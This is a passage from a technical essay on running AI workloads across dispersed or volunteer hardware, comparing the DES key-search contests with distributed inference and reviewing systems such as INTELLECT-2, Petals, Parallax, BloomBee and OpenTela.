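NIST was already looking for a successor to DES when the contests began. It had said in 1993 that it would consider stronger alternatives, and it announced the effort to replace DES on 2 January 1997, nearly four weeks before RSA opened its first contest. The contests, and above all Deep Crack, changed the status of DES before its replacement was ready. In November 1999, NIST's *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) restricted DES to existing systems and recommended Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times with different keys. The Advanced Encryption Standard followed in December 2001, and NIST withdrew DES in 2005.

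### Key search compared with inference

Searching for a key is an almost ideal job for scattered computers because the machines need to communicate very little. When DESCHALL's server was handling 10,000 machines on its 28.8-kilobit line, each machine had less than three bits a second, or about 650 bytes per half-hour block. Inference needs nearly as little communication only when every machine holds the whole model.

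Memory makes that difficult. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up about 30,000 times the total memory of the computer that won the first contest. A block of keys can be made small enough to suit a slower machine, but a machine with half the memory a model needs cannot take on half of the requests in the same way.

Testing a claimed key took only one decryption. A report that a block did not contain the key was harder to trust, and a single false one could have made the whole search fail, so DESCHALL's program sent back extra data from its calculations to show that it had done the work. A chatbot's answer usually allows neither kind of check, because there is no single correct text to compare it with and running the request again takes as much computation as the first run. Some AI tasks, such as writing a program that must pass given tests, are closer to key search because the tests can check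 the result.

Diffie saw another limit in borrowed machines. He wrote that they were fine for winning contests, but that serious codebreakers must keep their work secret and so need hardware they can protect from scrutiny. RSA's volunteers could work in the open because the answer was meant to be published, but people who send private documents to an AI model need secrecy, as codebreakers do.

The biggest difference between the DES searches and a pool that runs AI models as a counterweight is that the searches had a fixed goal. The volunteers didn't have to match the NSA's computers. They had to search a fixed number of keys once, and a single decrypted message was enough to prove their point permanently. Defenders could then make such searches impractical by using longer keys. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, and the joint search of 1999 would need about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> years to try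 every key of that length. A pool that runs AI models would have to keep producing useful work for as long as the concentrated actor did, while that actor kept buying hardware.

A small nonprofit, not a government or corporation, paid for Deep Crack and published the complete design so that others could build their own. Its success counts against relying on idle home computers, but it is a good precedent for citizens who pool their money to buy the right equipment.

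## Which AI workloads split into independent tasks?

Many AI jobs split into independent tasks, as the search for a DES key does. In others, each step needs the result of the one before, so extra machines help very little. Some jobs fall in between, with parts that run separately for a while and then have to exchange results. This assumes that every node holds a complete copy of the model.

### Requests, documents and repositories

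Requests from different users are the simplest workload to split, because no answer depends on another. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts typical home connections at 20 to 500 megabits a second, which is ample for prompts and answers. But if a node drops out halfway through answering a live request, another has to start again while the user waits.

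Offline jobs can tolerate delays in individual answers as long as total output per hour is high. Chen and colleagues designed their system for jobs like these, such as processing large sets of documents, generating reports and captioning photos. If a document is lost, a coordinator can resend it the next day, much as BOINC resends a lost job.

Dividing the documents is easier than combining the results. Ten thousand nodes can each summarise one contract, but producing a single overview requires a model to read the summaries. If the model can read a hundred at a time, this takes two more rounds, the first using a hundred nodes and the second using one. Finding contradictions between contracts takes far more work because 10,000 contracts form about 50 million pairs, though a pool can check the pairs separately.

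A search for security flaws across many code repositories can be split by repository. Each node needs its repository's code and a sandbox, an isolated environment for running it. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 20,000 ready-made sandbox images with GitHub projects installed. Nodes that each see only one project will miss flaws that arise from how two projects interact.

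Badly chosen software can make independent tasks wait for each other. When Senghaas and colleagues spread inference over hundreds of GPUs with the standard method of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, total output soon stopped growing. Output grew in proportion to the number of machines once they ran each eight-GPU machine as a separate server and handed out requests in turn.

### Repeated attempts at one problem

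A pool can also set many nodes to work on the same problem. A model picks its tokens partly at random, so copies of it usually write different answers to the same prompt. If each attempt is correct with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

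Suppose a model solves a hard problem only 1% of the time. The chance of at least one correct answer is 63% after 100 independent attempts and 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 99% after 500. The nodes don't have to communicate, so 500 nodes running one attempt each finish as soon as the slowest attempt does. The gains shrink as attempts are added, with the first hundred raising the chance of success by 63 percentage points and the last hundred by about one.

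The formula counts a success if at least one attempt is correct, but someone still has to find the correct answer. Of the 500 attempts, about five are correct and 495 are wrong. A checker that accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones will accept about five of each, so an accepted answer has an even chance of being right. Running 5,000 attempts doesn't improve those odds, because the number of accepted wrong answers grows in proportion to the number of correct ones. If the checker accepts only one in 10,000 wrong answers, an accepted answer is right 99% of the time.

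Reliable checkers are hard to build even for mathematics. Senghaas and colleagues used rules to compare each final answer with a known solution, but this rejected a noticeable share of correct answers, so they had a second model recheck the rejections. For programming problems, they ran up to 15 tests on each solution. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) gave no credit to solutions that passed only some of the tests, partly to discourage the model from memorising the public ones.

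The researchers already had the answers to these training problems, but someone who brings a new problem to a pool usually has no solution to compare with. They can still test a program or run a formal proof through a proof checker, but the only automatic check for an essay or a business strategy may be an evaluation by another model, which may make the same mistakes.

The attempts must also fail independently, but copies of one model share its weaknesses. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of all attempts on a set of problems. If it has the same 1% chance on every problem, 500 attempts on each will solve nearly all of them. But it may instead succeed 10% of the time on a tenth of the problems and never on the rest. About 44 attempts per problem will then solve almost everything the model can solve, and adding more nodes to the pool won't raise the share of problems solved above 10%.

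Jaghouar and colleagues found a similar divide. When they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a public set of mathematics problems, its scores barely improved. Its scores rose significantly when they kept only the problems it had solved between one and four times in eight tries. In their main experiments, they made 16 attempts at each problem and discarded the groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. Senghaas and colleagues used a similar filter. Both teams were choosing training data and did not measure how success rises over hundreds of attempts, but their filters suggest that the average success rate does not reliably predict what more attempts will achieve. A pool should stop working on a problem once it has a checked answer. If many attempts fail, the pool will probably gain more from trying a different model or prompt than from repeating the same attempt.

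### SYNTHETIC-2

Developers often train a model on synthetic data, which another model has written. Generating this data consists of independent requests, and nobody waits for any one of them. The startup Prime Intellect generated synthetic data on dispersed hardware in the summer of 2025. Its *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs joined within three days and that the run produced four million reasoning traces, which are worked answers that include the model's intermediate steps.

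DeepSeek-R1-0528, which the company considered the best open reasoning model at the time, answered a smaller set of difficult tasks. Three models with 4 to 32 billion parameters attempted the tasks that a program could check, and their success rates measured each task's difficulty.

Most of the GPUs were in data-centre machines. Forty-nine contributed nodes had eight H200s each and 43 had eight H100s each. Together these 736 GPUs made up 59% of the total and a larger share of the computing power. The rest included many gaming cards. A gaming card could run one of the small models, but DeepSeek-R1 needed a machine with 1,128 GB of GPU memory or two linked machines with 640 GB each. The run shows that a pool can combine equipment of very different sizes, but it is weaker evidence for what home computers can do.

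### INTELLECT-2

Reinforcement learning needs more communication. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The attempts within a round are independent, but the weights change after every round, so the nodes have to keep downloading new ones.

Prime Intellect tested this on dispersed hardware in spring 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained from QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight reasoning model. In each round, contributors' machines generated 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, while a central cluster that the team trusted did the training. Jaghouar and colleagues report that inference took about 4.5 times as much arithmetic as training, so the contributors did roughly four-fifths of the calculation.

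Epoch AI puts the number of nodes at more than 800, but when the run began in April, Clark (2025), in *Import AI 409*, counted only 18 distinct contributors, in America, Australia and northern Europe. The paper's acknowledgements also list 18 names, at least one of which appears to belong to an author. If the node and contributor counts are both right, the average contributor brought more than 40 nodes, and a few withdrawals could have removed much of the pool.

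Each round had three stages. Sending the new 62 GB of weights to the nodes took 14 minutes on average. In the experiment with shorter answers, the nodes then needed about 22 minutes to supply enough checked attempts, and the trainer took another 22 to learn from them. The stages would have taken almost an hour in sequence, so the team ran them at the same time by letting the nodes use weights two or more rounds old. In an earlier test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, attempts from weights up to four rounds old had worked as well as fresh ones.

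Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) calls inference "embarrassingly parallel and communication-free". The attempts within a round do run independently, but nodes have to download new weights between rounds. The average transfer ran at about 590 megabits a second, faster than any of the home connections that Chen and colleagues describe. At 20 megabits a second, one set of weights would take almost seven hours to download. The servers kept only the five latest versions, so they would have deleted that set long before the download finished. A pool that only runs a finished model avoids this problem because it sends the weights to each node once.

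The resulting model was slightly better than QwQ-32B at mathematics and programming and slightly worse at following instructions.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics contest) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

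Prime Intellect attributes the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already undergone. The model also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which was one of the run's aims. The run provides good evidence that dispersed machines can supply a trainer with useful attempts on time, but little evidence of how much such training could improve a model.

### Why INTELLECT-3 ran in one cluster

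After SYNTHETIC-2, Prime Intellect announced that it would use the data for another distributed reinforcement-learning run. INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, drew on that data for its programming problems, but the company trained it on 512 H200s in a single cluster over two months. For the reinforcement learning, Senghaas and colleagues used 44 machines for inference and 16 for training. Nearly three-quarters of these machines were doing the kind of work that contributors had done for INTELLECT-2.

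The model's size probably had a lot to do with the change. INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 212 GB at 16 bits per parameter. At the average speed of the INTELLECT-2 transfers, sending them to the nodes would take 48 minutes, while a training round took only 25. The cluster's 400-gigabit links could carry them in about four seconds, which let the team load new weights into the inference machines in the middle of an attempt. Without such updates, each round took more than twice as long. Fewer contributors could have taken part, too, because even an 8-bit version of the model needs far more memory than a gaming card has. According to the hosting company FriendliAI's *INTELLECT 3*, that version runs on one H200 and the 16-bit model on two.

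The attempts had also become longer and more complicated. In the software tasks, the model could take up to 200 turns, running commands and editing files in a sandbox. To check programming answers, the team ran more than 4,000 sandboxes at once. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* identifies the slowest attempts in each round as a bottleneck when tasks are long. Machines of very different speeds would make this bottleneck worse. Before the reinforcement learning, the team had fine-tuned the model on existing examples. In that stage, all 512 GPUs worked on a single training run and had to exchange data constantly.

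None of this ruled out a dispersed run. Senghaas and colleagues accepted attempts that spanned up to eight versions of the weights, and a 48-minute delay is only about two rounds. Epoch AI expects INTELLECT-3's success to prepare the way for larger decentralised runs, but a single cluster was probably just faster and easier to manage. Prime Intellect's *Writings* lists posts up to April 2026, and no title after SYNTHETIC-2 announces another dispersed run. So a company that had built its own software for dispersed hardware still preferred a cluster for its strongest model.

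### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that can't be divided limits how much extra processors can speed it up. If *s* is the share of the work that can be divided and *N* the number of machines, the job runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*N*).

As *N* grows, *s*/*N* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *s*). If 95% of a job can be split between machines (*s* = 0.95), the limit is 1/0.05 = 20, however many machines are used. The table shows how quickly the benefit of adding machines shrinks.

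| Machines | Speed-up if 50% divides | Speed-up if 95% divides | Speed-up if 99% divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 91 |
| No limit | 2 | 20 | 100 |

INTELLECT-2 would have hit such a limit if its stages had run one after another. A round would have taken 58 minutes, and more nodes could have shortened only the 22 minutes of attempts, so even infinitely many nodes would have made a round just 1.6 times faster. Overlapping the stages avoided this limit, but it meant using somewhat outdated weights.

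The law concerns jobs of a fixed size, so it doesn't prevent a pool that receives twice as many separate requests from using twice as many machines. Concentrated actors face the same limit on indivisible work, but they can run that work on their fastest machines, which a pool of older or slower hardware may be unable to match.

### Agents, research and planning

An AI agent works through a task by running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Hardly any of this work can be split among nodes, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. An agent that takes 200 turns and writes 500 tokens in each has to produce 100,000 tokens in sequence, however many nodes the pool has. That takes about eight minutes on the fastest host of Kimi K2.6, plus the time the commands take.

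Running the whole task several times can make success more likely. If each turn has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, an agent gets through 200 turns only 13% of the time. Ten independent runs give a 76% chance that at least one succeeds, and thirty give almost 99%, provided that a checker can identify the successful run. The answer still takes at least as long as a single successful run.

Teams of agents divide a large task among themselves. Suppose a software project takes one agent 20 hours. One hour is spent planning and merging the finished parts, and the other 19 hours of work can be split evenly among any number of agents. Nineteen agents could finish in two hours, and 190 in an hour and six minutes. In practice, the undivided part tends to grow with the team. If each of the 190 agents sends back a report of 1,000 tokens, whoever merges the work has to read 190,000 tokens before fixing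 any conflicts. The messages are small enough for a home connection, so the main delays are waiting for the slowest agent, then reading and reconciling the results.

Research alternates between experiments that can run independently and decisions that depend on their results. The Folding@home scientists needed several rounds of simulations to choose their starting shapes, and an AI system doing research would likewise have to read the results of one set of experiments before choosing the next. A thousand nodes can run more experiments in each round, which may reduce the number of rounds, but the rounds must still run in order.

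A pool can't work far ahead by preparing for every possible result, because the number of possibilities grows too fast. If each step has three possible outcomes, covering six steps in advance takes 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 nodes, and covering twelve takes more than half a million. Planning has the same problem when each decision depends on how an opponent or a market responds to the last. In such contests, the party that completes each step sooner can make more decisions in the same time, and having many slower machines in reserve matters less.

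The table sorts the workloads roughly by how much their parts must communicate. The memory a node needs depends mainly on the model. At four bits per parameter, a full copy takes 14 GB for Qwen3.8 27B, 500 GB for Kimi K2.6, and more for the largest models.

| Workload | Divisibility | Tolerance of delay | Checkability | Minimum memory per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user requests | Complete | Low, because a user is waiting | Often only the user's judgement | Full copy, plus a KV cache for each user |
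| Bulk document processing | Complete until someone combines the results | Hours or days | Spot checks against the documents | Full copy, often of a small model |
| Synthetic data generation | Complete | Hours or days | Good for mathematics and code with known answers | About 8 GB for a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits; 1,128 GB for DeepSeek-R1 in SYNTHETIC-2, or 640 GB on each of two linked machines |
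| Repeated attempts at one problem | Complete, with shrinking gains | High, unless the answer is urgent | Good for tested code and formal proofs, poor for essays | Full copy |
| Searches across code repositories | By repository, missing flaws that span several | Hours or days | Good if a test can trigger the flaw | Full copy, plus ordinary memory for the sandbox |
| Reinforcement-learning attempts | Complete within a round | A few rounds, or an hour or two | Good, because the problems come with answers or tests | Full copy of the latest weights: 62 GB for INTELLECT-2, about 212 GB for INTELLECT-3 |
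| Teams of agents | Partial, limited by planning and merging | Moderate for subtasks, low for the plan | Good for tested code, otherwise uneven | Full copy, plus a KV cache for each agent on the node |
| One long agent run | Almost none | Low, because delays add up over the turns | Sometimes good for the final result, rarely for single steps | Full copy, plus a long KV cache, about 2 GB for 65,000 tokens with Kimi K2.6 |

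## Can one large model run across many machines on the internet?

Few privately owned machines have enough memory for a full copy of a strong model. A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB, so storing the 500 GB of Kimi K2.6's four-bit weights takes at least sixteen cards. Together they have 512 GB, which leaves only 12 GB for KV caches and everything else. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least 44 cards.

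If the sixteen cards are in sixteen homes, they have to exchange intermediate results for every token. How much this slows the model depends on how the pool divides it.

### Three ways to split a model

A language model is a stack of layers. Kimi K2.6 has 61, according to NVIDIA (2026). It represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. Each layer transforms the list and passes it to the next, and the output of the last layer determines the next token.

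Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a few consecutive layers of the stack. The first machine computes its layers and sends the resulting list to the second machine, which computes the next few, and so on. Only one list crosses the network at each boundary between machines.

Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer, so all the machines work on the same layer at once. They must combine their partial results before any of them can start the next layer. A model with 61 layers therefore needs at least 61 exchanges per token. Chen and colleagues note that, in practice, this confines the method to a single machine or a tightly linked cluster.

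Mixture-of-experts models can also be divided a third way, called expert parallelism, in which each machine holds some of the experts from every layer. This suits data centres, but over the internet it is even slower than tensor parallelism. In 60 of K2.6's layers, each token's numbers would have to travel to the machines that hold the chosen experts, and the results back again. Since each token uses only a few experts, the machines also have little to compute between messages.

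The table assumes that a message takes 20 milliseconds (ms) to travel between two homes and ignores all other delays.

| Division of Kimi K2.6 | Network trips per token | Delay per token |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy on one machine | None | None |
| By layers, over sixteen machines | 16 | 320 ms |
| Inside layers | At least 61 | At least 1,220 ms |
| By experts | About 120 | About 2,400 ms |

Sixteen machines is the best case for the pipeline. Each of K2.6's layers with experts takes about 8.3 GB, so a 32 GB card can hold only three whole layers. A practical pipeline would need about twenty cards, with a delay of about 400 ms.

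### How long a token takes

The time for one hop between machines is

latency + data sent ÷ bandwidth.

At two bytes per number, K2.6's list of 7,168 numbers takes up about 14 kilobytes (KB). A connection of 100 megabits a second can send that in 1.1 ms, so nearly all of the 21 ms hop is latency. Fifteen hops take the token from the first machine to the last, and a sixteenth returns the result to the first machine so it can start the next token. The latency of sixteen hops adds up to 320 ms, which would limit the system to about three tokens a second even if computation and data transfer took no time.

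Computation adds little delay. For each token, the cards together read about 16 GB of active weights, which takes about 9 ms at the RTX 5090's rated memory bandwidth. With a single user, every card is idle more than 99% of the time.

An agent that has to write a million tokens in sequence would spend 320,000 seconds, or 3.7 days, on network delay alone. The fastest commercial host of K2.6, at 205 tokens a second, would finish in 81 minutes. A faster internet connection would save only about a millisecond per hop. The agent gets faster only if the chain has fewer or shorter hops, or if each trip through the chain yields more than one token.

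Batching uses the idle cards. If a hundred requests move through the chain together, each can still receive nearly three tokens a second, so the pool produces almost 300 tokens a second in total. The agent's own request runs no faster, so the agent still waits 3.7 days. A hundred KV caches of 265 MB each would also take up 26.5 GB, more memory than the sixteen cards have free.

Bandwidth limits the chain's total output. A link of 100 megabits a second can carry about 870 lists a second, so the chain can't produce more than about 870 tokens a second, however powerful the cards are. At 20 megabits a second, the limit is about 170.

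Long prompts use even more bandwidth. Prefilling an 8,000-token prompt sends 8,000 lists, or 115 megabytes, over every link, which takes nine seconds at 100 megabits a second. If each machine waits for the entire prompt before passing anything on, the prompt takes more than two minutes to reach the last card. Sending it in small pieces cuts the total to just over nine seconds, but an agent will face that delay every time it opens a long file.

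### Petals

The Petals project, begun in 2022, ran a pipeline of this kind on volunteers' machines. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. Each volunteer's server holds several consecutive layers and lists in a shared directory which layers it has and how fast it is. The user's computer keeps only the part of the model that converts between text and numbers, which for BLOOM is less than 3% of the weights. That computer also measures the delay to each server and picks the fastest chain of servers that covers every layer.

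Home servers can go offline at any moment, taking their KV caches with them. The user's computer therefore keeps a copy of the data sent to each stage. When a server fails, the computer finds another with the same layers and resends the data so the replacement can rebuild the lost cache. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a small model with one failure per thousand transfers. Petals' method generated 1,024 tokens at 7.8 tokens a second, compared with 0.5 when starting over after each failure.

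A chain of home computers would need this protection constantly. If each desktop is available 60% of the time, as Anderson estimated, and they switch on and off independently, a fixed chain of sixteen would be complete only 0.03% of the time. Keeping a complete chain available 99% of the time would take eight cards for every set of layers, or 128 in all. Petals can work with fewer because its servers switch to whichever layers lack hosts. But unless a server running K2.6 already had the new weights on disk, it would first have to download about 31 GB, which takes 42 minutes at 100 megabits a second.

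The table shows how fast Petals and two alternatives ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM for one user. The delays are for a round trip.

| Hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Three A100 data-centre chips in one machine | 2.46 |
| Petals on three A100 servers, 1 gigabit a second, under 5 ms | 1.71 |
| Petals on three A100 servers, 100 megabits a second, 100 ms | 1.23 |
| Petals on fourteen servers in Europe and North America | 0.83 |
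| One GPU that loads the weights from ordinary memory, theoretical best | 0.18 |
| The same method, as measured | 0.05 |

The fourteen servers came from private owners and university labs and held a mix of gaming and workstation cards. Borzunov and colleagues mainly compare Petals with offloading (the last two rows), in which a single GPU reloads the whole model from ordinary memory for every token. The servers were more than four times as fast as offloading could be at best, a real gain for a researcher with one GPU. But they were only a third as fast as one machine with three A100s, and would have needed two weeks to write a million tokens.

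The public network grew to cover larger models. In a copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, the project invites volunteers to host parts of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. But RepositoryStats' *bigscience-workshop / petals* lists a version from September 2023 as the latest release, and by May 2026 SourcePulse's *petals by bigscience-workshop* showed no code changes for two years. The project appears dormant, though a few volunteers may still run servers.

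### Parallax

Petals lets each server choose its own layers, which can produce long chains with slow machines in the middle. *PARALLAX* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that plans the whole pool at once.

Parallax first decides how many copies of the model the pool should hold. For each possible number of copies *k*, it calculates the score

*k*<sup>α</sup> / (*T* + *h* × *r*),

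where *T* is the computing time for one copy, *h* the average number of machines per copy and *r* the time for a hop. The setting α determines how much weight total capacity gets against speed. More copies let the pool serve more requests at once, while longer chains make each request slower, so the plan favours many copies on few machines each. It also keeps each copy within one region. When a request arrives, Parallax uses recent measurements of every machine and link to find the fastest route through the layers, and it can combine layers from different copies.

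Tong and colleagues compared Parallax with HexGen, an earlier system for mixed hardware, on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B. Parallax handled 1.58 times as many requests per second as HexGen on average, and up to 3.6 times as many. The 3.6-fold difference occurred under the heaviest load, where Parallax completed only 0.40 requests per second and HexGen 0.11.

The paper's summary mentions "real volunteer nodes", but the test used seven rented gaming cards in separate data centres, about 10 ms apart. The model had to be split because Tong and colleagues ran it at 16 and 8 bits per parameter, where it takes up 64 and 32 GB, more than any card in the test could hold. At four bits it would take up 16 GB, and each of the seven cards could have run its own copy with no network delay, though with some loss of accuracy.

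### BloomBee

Before designing their own system, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how long GPUs in a pipeline wait for the network. They used the Petals software to run LLaMA-30B, an older model from Meta, on three machines, with 32 requests in each batch. Each machine had one RTX 5090 and held a third of the model's layers.

With all three machines in one data centre, the network time that did not overlap with computation was 10.06 ms, or 17.8% of inference time. With one machine each in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, it rose to 57.91 ms, which was 56.6% of inference time and 1.4 times as long as the GPUs spent computing.

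The increase probably comes from limited bandwidth more than from distance. Each stage sent 416 KB, or 13 KB for each of the 32 requests, which takes about 44 ms over the slower of the two links, at 76.5 megabits a second. Bandwidth is therefore the main source of delay for a large batch, whereas a single user of a pipeline waits mainly because of latency.

BloomBee, which Chen and colleagues then built on top of Petals, is designed to reduce both delays. Its planner measures every GPU and link, then calculates how many consecutive layers each machine should hold. It gives no layers to a machine whose connection would add more time than its GPU saves. BloomBee can also move KV caches from the GPU to the computer's ordinary memory, so that each GPU can hold more layers and the chain needs fewer machines. On links of 20 megabits a second, two GPUs with their caches moved this way produced 21.6%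 more output than three GPUs without it.

The second technique is to divide each batch of requests into micro-batches. After a GPU finishes the first sixteen requests, it starts on the other sixteen while the first results travel to the next machine. In a steady flow, each stage takes as long as the slower of computation and transfer, rather than the sum of the two. Micro-batching raised total output by 5% on links of 250 megabits a second and by almost 40% on links of 20 megabits a second.

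BloomBee also compresses the data without changing any of the numbers. Each number takes up two bytes. The first holds the sign and rough size and follows repetitive patterns, while the second looks almost random. BloomBee separates the first bytes from the second so that a compression program can find the patterns. For LLaMA-30B, this cut the data sent per hop from 416 KB to 313 KB. Together, compression and micro-batches raised output by 76% at 20 megabits a second. At 500 megabits a second, neither was worth the extra work, so BloomBee switches them off.

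In a test across the real internet, with an A100 in California and gaming cards in New Jersey and Canada, BloomBee produced a total of 108 tokens a second for 32 requests, or about 3.4 per request. Petals produced a total of 89, and Helix, another system for scattered hardware, produced 66. BloomBee's largest advantage over Petals was on simulated links of 20 megabits a second, where it produced 67 tokens a second, 1.76 times as many as Petals.

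Parallax and BloomBee report their headline gains over other decentralised systems. Neither paper compares its system with a data-centre server running standard software, so gains of 3.6 or 1.76 times don't show how close a pool comes to a data centre. On its fastest test network, at 45 gigabits a second, BloomBee still ran on single gaming cards joined into a pipeline. A data centre gets far more tokens from each chip, and its faster network is only part of the reason.

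### Guessing several tokens at once

Speculative decoding can also reduce the delay by producing more than one token per trip through the pipeline. A small, fast draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. In the standard version, the output has the same statistical distribution as the large model's own, so quality does not drop.

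*Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates the time saved on a chain of machines. Let *c* be the computing time per token and *H* the network time for one trip through the chain. Producing *k* tokens one at a time takes *k*(*c* + *H*). If the large model accepts *k* guesses in one trip, the time falls to about *kc* + *H*, because the *k* tokens share one network delay.

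Suppose the sixteen homes run Kimi K2.6 with a draft model that guesses eight tokens at a time, and the large model accepts four. Each hop now carries eight lists and takes 29 ms at 100 megabits a second. The full trip takes 467 ms, or 117 ms per accepted token, which gives between eight and nine tokens a second. If computation took no time, the agent with a million tokens to write would finish in 32 hours instead of 3.7 days.

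Song and colleagues achieved speed-ups of up to 2.56 times on a programming test and 2.59 times on school mathematics. But their machines were linked by InfiniBand, a data-centre network, at 100 gigabits a second, so the results are weak evidence about home connections. They also relaxed the check for tokens that seemed unimportant, so the output is no longer exactly the large model's own. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.3% to 91.7% on the mathematics problems.

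With large batches, speculation can make a pipeline slower. Each guess adds another list to send at every hop, and BloomBee's links were already full. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier that runs on the first machine and discards unlikely guesses before they cross the network. It removed 60% of the data and kept 96% of the acceptance rate, but still helped only on fast connections.

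| Link speed | Ordinary decoding, tokens per second | Pruned speculation, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 45 gigabits a second | 104 | 117 |
| 500 megabits a second | 102 | 103 |
| 250 megabits a second | 95 | 75 |

Most home connections are in or below the range where speculation stopped helping. BloomBee calculates a break-even bandwidth from the batch size, the number of guesses and the usual acceptance rate, and returns to ordinary decoding when the link is slower than that. So speculation suits a pool with few users, but not one that runs large batches on slow links.

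*WANSpec* (Martin and Dogar, 2026) uses speculation to let weaker hardware help run a strong model. It keeps the whole large model in one data centre and moves only the draft model to another site. The remote machine keeps guessing ahead while the large model checks earlier guesses, which hides part of the delay. If the next guesses will arrive too late, the data centre runs its own copy of the draft model. Between sites on the US east coast, this moved half of the draft model's steps out of the data centre and slightly shortened the total time. A home GPU could do the same job, but it would handle only the smallest part of the computation.

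### Prefill at one site, decode at another

Recent systems send data between sites once per request instead of once per token. One site processes the prompt (prefill) and sends the finished KV cache to a second site, which generates the answer (decode). Both sites need a full copy of the model, but each can use chips that suit its stage, with fast arithmetic for prefill and high memory bandwidth for decode.

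The KV cache is much larger than a prompt. K2.6's cache for 8,500 tokens would take 21 seconds to send at 100 megabits a second, or a fifth of a second at 10 gigabits. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports that a server with eight H200 chips produces about 60 gigabits of cache data a second when it reads 32,000-token prompts with MiniMax-M2.5. With Ring-2.5-1T, a trillion-parameter model, the rate is 2.6 gigabits a second, because most of that model's layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a record that grows with the text.

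Even 2.6 gigabits a second is at least five times what a typical home connection carries, but data centres can rent such links. The Moonshot system sends only long prompts to the remote site, because short ones gain too little from faster chips to justify the transfer. In a case study with an internal trillion-parameter model, its throughput was 54% higher than that of a cluster with one type of chip. But the mixed hardware cost more, and at equal cost the gain was about 15%.

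Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *PDD* that moving a cache between data centres over ordinary links took 1 to 20 seconds, about half the total time for the short answers that agents often request. In their design, a few chips at the first site start writing the answer while the cache travels. When the cache arrives, the second site receives the tokens written so far, recomputes the small missing part of the cache and continues the answer. This reduced the wait for the first token by about 46% for the slowest tenth of requests. The design relies on agents resending mostly the same text, so the second site already has about 90% of the average cache.

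These methods would suit a pool of universities or small hosting companies with different kinds of chip. But they are just as useful to a company that owns many data centres, so they don't narrow the gap between the pool and the company.

### When a full copy beats splitting

Recent tools for pooled hardware split a model only when necessary. Mesh LLM joins spare GPUs into a network without a central server. In the version that the payments company Block publishes, a machine that can hold the whole model always runs it alone, according to Block's *Mesh LLM*. If no machine can, the software divides the model's layers among the nearest peers, excluding any with a delay above 80 ms.

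The same version handles mixture-of-experts models differently, giving every node the most frequently used experts and a share of the others. Each node answers requests without contacting any other node. This removes the network delay, but each node runs a reduced model that lacks the experts that don't fit in its memory. Block's description includes no measurement of how much worse the answers become. By July 2026, *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) described the main project as splitting its largest mixture-of-experts models by layers, which keeps every expert available.

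In benchmarks from Mesh LLM, splitting a model that could run on one computer made it slower. A 17 GB model ran at 68 tokens a second on one Apple computer, 21 when split over two on the same Wi-Fi network, and 12 to 13 over three. Split between Sydney and Queensland, with a network round trip of about 20 ms, it ran at 10 to 25 tokens a second.

Routing complete requests is far less sensitive to distance. Martin and Dogar timed a small Claude model in several of Amazon's cloud regions and found that queues in busy regions sometimes delayed a request more than sending it to another continent would have. A pool with full copies of the model in many places can likewise send each request to an idle copy.

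The best evidence that this works over a long period comes from Switzerland. *OpenTela* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that joins the computing clusters of several research institutions. Each machine announces which models it is running, every node keeps its own list of the others, and the system sends each request to a cluster that already has the model. In 22 months it served 13 million requests and 15 billion tokens to more than a thousand researchers. The average of only about 260 tokens a second reflects the researchers' demand more than the hardware's limits. The system's nodes are machines in professionally run clusters, and it has lasted far longer than any of the tests of split models.

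A full copy of the model at each site is therefore better whenever a site can hold one, and a site can be a room with several machines. If the sixteen owners put their RTX 5090s in one office with a delay of half a millisecond per hop, the network would add 8 ms per token instead of 320 ms. Reading the weights would take another 9 ms, so the same cards running the same model would ideally generate nearly 60 tokens a second, about twenty times the speed across sixteen homes. The Wi-Fi test suggests that real software would be much slower than this ideal.

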